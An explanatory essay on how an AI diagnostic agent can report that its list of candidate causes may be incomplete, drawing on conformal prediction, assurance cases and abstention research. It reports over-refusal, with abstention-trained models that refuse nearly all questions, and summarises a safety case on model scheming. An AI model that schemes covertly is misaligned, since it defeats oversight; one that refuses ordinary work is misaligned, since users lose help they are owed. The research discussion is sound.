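Suppose the shop fails for two minutes at the start of every hour. Failures this regular might occur in 1 of every 1,000 outages caused by a release, 2 of every 1,000 caused by traffic, 1 of every 1,000 caused by the network and 4 of every 1,000 caused by the database. If the four causes started out equally probable, Bayes' rule on the closed list would give the database a probability of 0.5. But even the largest p(h), the database's, is only 0.004, which suggests that the cause is something nobody listed, perhaps an hourly job. With a threshold of 0.01, the check raises a false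 alarm in at most 1% of cases where the true cause is on the list.

Robotics researchers have used this idea in reward learning, in which a machine infers from people's behaviour what it should aim for. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot arm to keep it away from her body. The robot can represent distance from the table but not distance from people. The push happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learning method, which assumes that one of the robot's hypotheses is correct, infers that she wants the arm lower.

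Bobu and colleagues had the robot compare the person's push with the most efficient push for the same result:

1. The robot measures how the push changed the features it knows about, such as the distance from the table.
2. It calculates the smallest push, u*, that would have produced the same changes.
3. It compares this with the actual push, u, to estimate a confidence β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)], where k is the number of dimensions of the push and ‖u‖ its size.
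4. The lower β is, the less the robot changes its objective.

For an arm with seven joints, k is 7. If the actual push has a squared size of 10 and the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 9, β is 3.5, and lowering the arm is a plausible aim. If the smallest sufficient push is only 1 on the same measure, β is about 0.4. Most of the person's effort then did nothing to lower the arm, so she probably wanted something else.

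In a test with 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot could represent what the person was correcting. The method makes the robot less likely to learn the wrong lesson, but it does not reveal what the person wanted when the robot can't represent it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the approach to demonstrations of whole movements and identified its main weakness. When a person wants something the robot can't represent, one of the robot's hypotheses may still fit the movement fairly well. The robot then treats the mismatch as slight clumsiness by the person. This is more likely when the robot has many hypotheses, because more of them could fit by accident. More demonstrations help only if they are varied enough that no single wrong hypothesis fits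 them all.

More recently, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, built a system that detects which features a person's demonstrations have left unclear, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address them. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's objectives better than asking at random or collecting demonstrations passively. But the system can only name features it already represents.

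*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) similarly asks people to choose between options, and explicitly assumes that the robot has a set of candidate features. A language model may generate these from a description of the task, in which case the incomplete list may be the language model's.

### Answer sets with an entry for "something else"

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It uses past cases with known answers to work out how inclusive the sets must be. The guarantee holds if the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

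Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, point out that ordinary versions of the method also assume that every possible answer has already appeared. If 15% of new incidents have a cause never seen before, a set built from recorded causes can contain the true cause at most 85% of the time, whatever rate the operator asked for.

Their solution is to add a "joker" to the set, which stands for every answer not yet seen. The procedure leaves it out only if there is enough evidence that the new case is of a familiar kind. Without looking at the details of the case, that evidence is the number

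(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1),

which is the Good–Turing estimate with a small correction. For the 40 incidents it is 7/41, or 0.17. If the operator accepts a 5% risk of wrongly leaving out the joker, the joker stays, because 0.17 is more than 0.05.

The details of the new incident can change this result. The procedure replaces M₁ with the number of once-seen incidents that look at least as ordinary as the new one. If the new incident looks more ordinary than all six, the result is 1/41, or 0.02, and the joker can be dropped.

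Xie and colleagues prove that the resulting sets contain the right answer, or the joker when the answer is new, at least as often as the operator specified. They tested an adjusted version on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a target of 80%. Its coverage stayed close to 80% throughout. The ordinary method fell short when it had few reference photographs, because many of the faces were new. The adjusted version gives smaller sets, but its guarantee is weaker because it relies on having many past cases.

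Even the full guarantee holds only on average over all cases. In simulations where new labels were very rare, the adjusted method always left out the joker, so it never covered a new label. It still met its 90% target overall because labels seen at most once made up only about 1% of the cases. An investigator who cares most about novel causes could therefore miss all of them even when the 90% guarantee holds.

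Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, apply the same idea to answers that a language model writes freely. Their method puts the same question to the model repeatedly and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then estimates two quantities:

- the missing mass, N₁/t, where t is the number of answers so far and N₁ the number of groups with one answer
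- how much one more answer would reduce it, 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of groups with two answers.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, two, one, one and one. The missing mass is 3/10, and an eleventh answer should lower it by about 2/100. The method stops when the expected reduction is too small to justify another query. If too much probability may still lie in unseen answers, the final set includes an "Everything Else" entry.

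A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a missing mass of zero by this formula. The missing mass describes what the model might output next and does not measure correctness. Noorani and colleagues therefore calibrate the sets on questions with known answers. They prove that the sets then reach the target rate on average if the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions.

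The table shows their results on three tests with two older models, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. A set that includes "Everything Else" always counts as correct, so every error comes from the other sets. The last column, calculated from this, shows how often those sets were wrong.

| Test | Target | Measured coverage | Sets with "Everything Else" | Other sets that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
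| Geometric shapes | 60% | 61% | 7% | about 42% |
| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | about 39% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 95% | 16% | about 6% |

Coverage was on target in all three tests. The method also used the "Everything Else" entry less often than two earlier methods that the researchers had modified to include it. On the mathematics questions, for example, the earlier methods used it in 61% and 70% of sets. But a low coverage target allows many errors, so a set without "Everything Else" is reassuring only if the target is high. In the test on shapes, about two in five sets without it lacked the right answer.

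To calibrate such sets for outages, an operator would need a record of many past incidents with independently established causes. A new company has no such record, and an older company's record may cover systems that have since changed.

### Causes that no search would produce

None of these methods can account for a kind of cause that no search or past case would reveal. Capture–recapture can't count it, because it has no chance of appearing on either list. Spangher and colleagues accept the same limit for their estimates, which cover only what more sampling could find.

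Good–Turing allows for new causes, but only at the rate at which new ones have appeared before, and the conformal methods have the same limit. A check of absolute fit can indicate that the list is missing a cause, even one nobody has imagined, but only if the evidence fits every listed candidate poorly. It can't identify the missing cause.

Unconceived alternatives in science are an extreme case. Two biologists of Darwin's time, working separately, could have listed the same theories of heredity and calculated that none was missing. Both would have missed the later theories, because the idea behind them had almost no chance of occurring to either biologist.

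## How an AI system can state that its list may be incomplete

An operator can't allow for a missing cause if the agent's report never mentions that one may be missing. The agent's first report on the outage consisted of a verdict and three rejections:

> The database caused the outage. The log shows no release today. Traffic is high, but the shop handled heavier traffic last month. The database server answers a ping, so the network is working.

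A more useful report would state where the candidates came from, how strong the evidence against each of them is, and what supports the survivor. It would also estimate the probability of an unlisted cause and name an observation that would reopen the question. With the figures calculated earlier for tests that miss a real cause 10% of the time, such a report might begin:

> The cause is undetermined. Of the four causes considered, a database fault is the most likely, but the cause is about twice as likely to be something not on the list.

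A table would follow:

| Candidate | Evidence so far | Weak point | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | No release in today's log | The log omits changes made by hand | 17% |
| Traffic | Heavier traffic did no harm last month | Traffic could still be one of several causes | 13% |
| Network | The database server answered a ping | The application server may use another route | 6% |
| Database | None for or against it | Nobody has run a test query | 21% |
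| Not on the list | None for or against it | Nobody has looked in front of the application server | 43% |

The report could then end:

> The four candidates come from general knowledge of web shops, not from this shop's manual or past incidents. The log contains every release made through the deployment system since Monday, so the search for releases of that kind is complete. The list may be missing causes between customers' browsers and the application server, because the agent has no access to that part of the system. The percentages assume a single cause and start from a guess that one outage in ten has an unlisted cause. Slow queries just before the outage would raise the probability that the database is the cause to 71%. A test query that works normally would be evidence against the database, and the agent would then need to reconsider the cause.

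An expired certificate is a fault in the part of the system the agent has not examined, because a browser checks the certificate before it sends the application server a request. Although the agent never thought of certificates, it can still report that it has not examined that part, which gives an operator a reason to look there.

### What makes a flag specific

The agent could instead have added "other causes are possible" to its first report. That is true of every outage, so the agent could attach the sentence to every report, whether or not its list was complete. By Bayes' rule, a warning that is equally likely with a complete or an incomplete list should not change the reader's estimate of whether the list is complete. A similar warning had little effect on the students who saw the pruned fault tree.

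Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater, and they have worked out what a useful one contains. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) divides each defeater into the flaw, the claim or component it affects, and why the doubt is reasonable. It studies 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and the machinery that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One is a doubt that the cruise control can keep a safe distance, because nobody has analysed how its radar and machine-learning system works internally.

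The revised outage report states that its list omits every possible cause in front of the application server because the agent has no access there, and that this omission weakens the conclusion about the database. The sentence "Other causes are possible" would not tell the reader which part of the list is in doubt or why.

Even a specific flag can be worthless. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial doubts that only inflate confidence. For example, an agent could list a solar flare as a candidate and get credit for ruling it out. The paper recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, especially if someone dismisses it, and the assumptions behind the dismissal. If the operator dismisses the doubt about the release log because they assume nobody can change the servers by hand, the record should include that assumption. Giving a new colleague direct access would then be a reason to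 reopen the question.

### Listing doubts in safety engineering

Engineers who have to show that a critical system is safe often write an assurance case, a structured argument that supports a claim with evidence. People who already believe the claim may look only for evidence that supports it. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. The inquiry found that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

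In eliminative argumentation, engineers look for reasons why a claim might be false. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), trace the idea to Francis Bacon and hold that confidence in a claim should grow only as people remove reasons to doubt it. A doubt may concern the claim itself, the evidence for it, or the step from the evidence to the claim.

Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device's keypad. The engineers identify three design errors that could lead to wrong entries: a user may press two keys at once, misread the markings, or press a key once and have it register twice. The argument is that the keypad is acceptable if the engineers have dealt with all the identified errors. Goodenough and colleagues attach a doubt to this inference, that the engineers may not have identified every relevant error. This makes the completeness assumption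 explicit, so somebody has to address it.

They also count the doubts about a claim and how many have been removed. For the claim that the markings are unambiguous, they list six doubts and remove four, which they write as "4|6". The remaining two are that the test users may have been untypical, and that the conditions in which they used the device may have been. The score is not a probability, and it leaves out any doubt that nobody thought of. A team that missed those two doubts would have scored 4|4, which counts as total confidence. The wording of the remaining doubts is more useful than the score, because readers can use it to decide what to test next.

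Diemert and colleagues acknowledge that listing doubts leaves open whether the list is complete. Answering that question takes a further argument, for example that experienced people used a systematic method to compile the list. Any remaining doubt should be disclosed to the people who will bear the risk.

An assurance case can also include evidence that doesn't exist yet. In one example, a sorting routine has passed code inspection and unit tests, which justifies moderate confidence that it has no defects. A formal proof would justify high confidence, so the case lists the proof and marks it as unavailable. The operator can likewise use the line about slow queries in the outage report to see what further evidence would be worth collecting.

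*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) treats a claim as unsupported while any doubt about it remains unanswered. In one example, an electrician argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. A separate "sideclaim" has to establish that these are the only things to consider. A reviewer objects that a part that works now may soon fail. Until someone answers the objection, the sideclaim counts as unsupported, and so does the conclusion that the light works.

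Evidence that the bulb is a long-life LED answers part of the objection, but the switch and the wiring could still fail, so the engineers have to extend the argument to cover future failures. They may also accept a doubt as a residual risk if they explain why it is tolerable. In the outage example, the sideclaim is that only the four listed causes could have taken the shop down. Under this rule, an open doubt about that sideclaim makes "the database caused the outage" unsupported, though not necessarily false, whereas a warning in a footnote would have left the conclusion unchanged.

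Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful use on real systems. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks its engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. A company's own account is weak evidence that the method finds more faults than an ordinary review.

### Safety cases for AI models

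AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about their models. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), because a model would need both great stealth and awareness of its own situation to do so, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers tested whether this account of the routes to harm was complete by looking for cases in which severe harm had occurred without any stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

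The second loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and both incidents were accidents. But the first loss alone casts doubt on the premise that ordinary oversight prevents severe harm unless someone evades it with exceptional skill.

DeepMind had listed some doubts about its own argument, but the reviewers objected that it had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They also wanted DeepMind to explain in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it. The review took about four months of one person's work, which is reasonable for a decision about a powerful model but not for most outages.

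*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. If the parts are independent and all must hold, 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one part is the claim that the developers have thought of every relevant threat, and they are 90% confident of it, their confidence in the whole argument can't exceed 90%, however good the other six parts are. Barrett and colleagues recommend using challengers from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

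*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of open doubts and explains that an open doubt shows where more evidence or argument is needed and is not evidence that the case will fail. Without that explanation, a reader might take a long list of open doubts as a sign of poor work.

### Several analysts with different methods

A wider search can find candidates that a single line of investigation would miss. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, describe a system that investigates software failures in driverless mining trucks at Volvo Autonomous Solutions. It starts from a short fault ticket and a recording of several gigabytes, and works as follows:

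1. It removes any theory about the cause from the ticket and keeps the description of what happened.
2. It builds a timeline of unusual events from the recording, mostly with conventional programs.
3. Four analysts, each a separate session of the same language model, study the timeline. One builds a fault tree, one asks repeated why-questions and sorts possible causes into categories, one traces the program code, and one looks for recent code changes that could have introduced the fault.
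4. If the ticket contained a theory, a fifth analyst looks for evidence for and against it.
5. Each analyst submits hypotheses on a form with fields for supporting evidence, counterevidence, predictions and open questions. It must fill in the counterevidence field, even if only to state that it found none.
6. The system merges matching hypotheses and ranks them, favouring those that several analysts reached.

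The analyst that looks for recent changes abstains unless it finds evidence of one, so it doesn't add weak candidates to the list. It abstained in 11 of 12 test incidents.

The top three hypotheses included the faulty file in 10 of the 12 incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent that used the same model and tools. With so few incidents, this difference could be due to chance. The median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

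One incident shows why the separation can matter. A truck under a reduced speed limit stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeat runs drove onto it. Briefly exceeding the limit had switched off the truck's search for dangerous terrain, but the person who reported the fault blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's hypotheses followed the reporter's theory. The analyst with the fault tree, who had not seen the theory, found the real fault, but the system ranked that fault third because no other analyst had found it. In a different incident, only the analyst with the reporter's theory found the right cause, so withholding the theory from every analyst would have been a mistake.

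The form has a field for the weaknesses of each hypothesis but none for the possibility that all of them are wrong. Two engineers who knew the eventual fixes rated the top three hypotheses for every incident. One accepted none of the three in 3 of the 12 incidents, and the other accepted none in 8. The ranking scores would not have identified these incidents, because they had almost no correlation with the engineers' ratings across incidents. An operator could print the range of 3 to 8 in 12 at the top of each new report as a rough estimate of how often all the top hypotheses are wrong.

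The system could also flag a known gap. Its timeline selects unusual events, so a cause that leaves nothing unusual behind, such as a message that never arrived, may not appear. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their paper, but an engineer needs to see it in the fault report. In two of the incidents where neither engineer accepted a hypothesis, both thought the timeline still narrowed the search to the right area.

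### Low confidence and the decision to answer

An agent may name a cause even when it has little confidence in it. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates this failure from misplaced confidence, using premature closure in medicine as its example. Misplaced confidence means rating a wrong diagnosis as very likely. When a model gives a diagnosis that it rates as unlikely, the fault is in its decision to answer, which may arise because its developers favoured responsiveness. A model may also keep ranking common diagnoses above other plausible ones, which makes its list too narrow.

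Depending on the failure, the remedy is better probability estimates, a better rule for when to answer, or a wider range of diagnoses. To tell these failures apart, Hu and colleagues suggest giving a model pairs of cases, one answerable and one with information missing, and recording its confidence and its decision. They don't carry out this test.

The agent's first outage report contains no probability, so the operator can't tell whether the agent left out a low estimate or made a bad one. If the agent had given the database a 21% chance and blamed it anyway, the new format would largely solve the problem by showing that figure. If it had given the database 95%, the format would only make a bad estimate more prominent. Operators seldom have a published record to check such figures against. Hu and colleagues surveyed the reports on major models released after GPT-4 and found none that measured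 how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### Training models to abstain

Even with a safety prompt, the models chose an option on nearly half of the items from which the correct answer had been removed. Handler and colleagues call for training that rewards abstention, but recent experiments show that such training can easily produce a model that abstains on nearly everything.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost λ points for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability p, answering earns on average

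p − λ(1 − p),

which is better than abstaining as long as λ is below p/(1 − p). The untrained model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the threshold was 2.34. With penalties at a quarter and at 80% of the threshold, the trained model abstained on only 1–3% of new problems, about the same as before training. With a penalty of four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight earlier attempts. A model that judged each problem separately would have kept answering those. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might learn the distinction better.

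The same thing can happen with a small reward for abstaining. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led a search agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Training only on example answers and refusals left the refusal rate too low, at around 10–13%. *TIAR* (2026) adjusts the reward during training based on the model's own attempts, to avoid such extremes.

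Abstain-R1, a model with 3 billion parameters, comes closer to what an outage report needs because it was also trained to state what information is missing. *DeclineCraft* (2026) found that it abstained correctly 87.7% of the time while attempting 73.1% of questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained correctly at the same rate while attempting 78.7%. Across the models tested, training for abstention mostly increased caution by reducing attempts, and did not improve the balance between the two. The test used new questions, so the models may do better on the tasks they were trained for. The figures also don't show whether Abstain-R1 correctly identified the missing information.

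A model's ability to abstain often fails to carry over to new subjects. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models that had learned to abstain in one domain did so poorly in others, and further training eroded the ability. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) therefore examines whether training works better than withholding answers below a confidence cutoff, and whether any gain holds on a different dataset. A developer should run both checks before paying for the training.

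Most of this work rewards either answering or abstaining. An investigator's report needs something in between, because "I don't know" wouldn't give the operator the three test results or the suggestion to look for slow queries.

### How readers respond to uncertainty

Hu and colleagues cite studies in which people overestimated a model's accuracy when they could not see its uncertainty. But they also cite studies which found that people often prefer confident, direct answers and may find hedging evasive. Blunt refusals frustrate users, who prefer a reply that gives at least some of the help they asked for. This is a reason to expect operators to prefer the revised outage report to a bare "undetermined".

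Those findings concern hedges and refusals in general, so they don't show whether a specific flag would lead an operator to the certificate. Researchers could test this by giving engineers the same incomplete list with a specific flag, a blanket warning or no warning, and counting how many in each group find the missing cause.

The revised report is also about seven times as long as the first. An operator whose shop is offline may read only the opening lines, so the odds of an unlisted cause belong there, with the table further down. If every report carries a flag, operators may stop reading the flags. Hu and colleagues point out that a system can use its uncertainty to decide when to search further, ask a question or call a person, and need not always display it.

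### When a flag would change a decision

Some warnings that a list may be incomplete would change what the reader does next, but there is a good argument against attaching one to every conclusion. Every conclusion about the world arguably assumes that nobody has overlooked anything, and a laboratory doesn't add this to each blood test, so it seems unfair to demand it of an AI agent every time. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise further doubts but in practice stop when no more seem credible.

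As before, waking the database engineer for nothing wastes 30 minutes. The operator could first spend five minutes on the open part of the list, which would reveal an unlisted cause half the time if there is one. If q is the probability of an unlisted cause, the search saves on average

q × 0.5 × 30 minutes,

which is more than the five minutes it takes if q is above one third. In the revised report q is 0.43, so the operator should search first. If the agent then found slow queries from just before the outage, q would fall to about 0.16. The search would save only about 2.4 minutes, and the operator should call the engineer without waiting.

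Now suppose the operator plans to restore the database from last night's backup, which would erase a day's orders that take ten hours to re-enter. If the cause lies elsewhere, those ten hours are wasted, so the same five-minute search is worthwhile if q is above 1/60. Even after finding the slow queries, the agent should warn the operator before a restore that its list of causes may be incomplete, although it could skip the warning before a phone call.

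This also shows how accurate the estimate of q has to be. If the agent had started with a probability of 0.05 for an unlisted cause instead of 0.10, q would have been about 0.26 after the three original tests. That is too low to justify a search before the phone call, so the operator's choice there depends on a guess about the starting probability. But 0.26 is still far above 1/60, so with either starting probability the operator should search before a restore.
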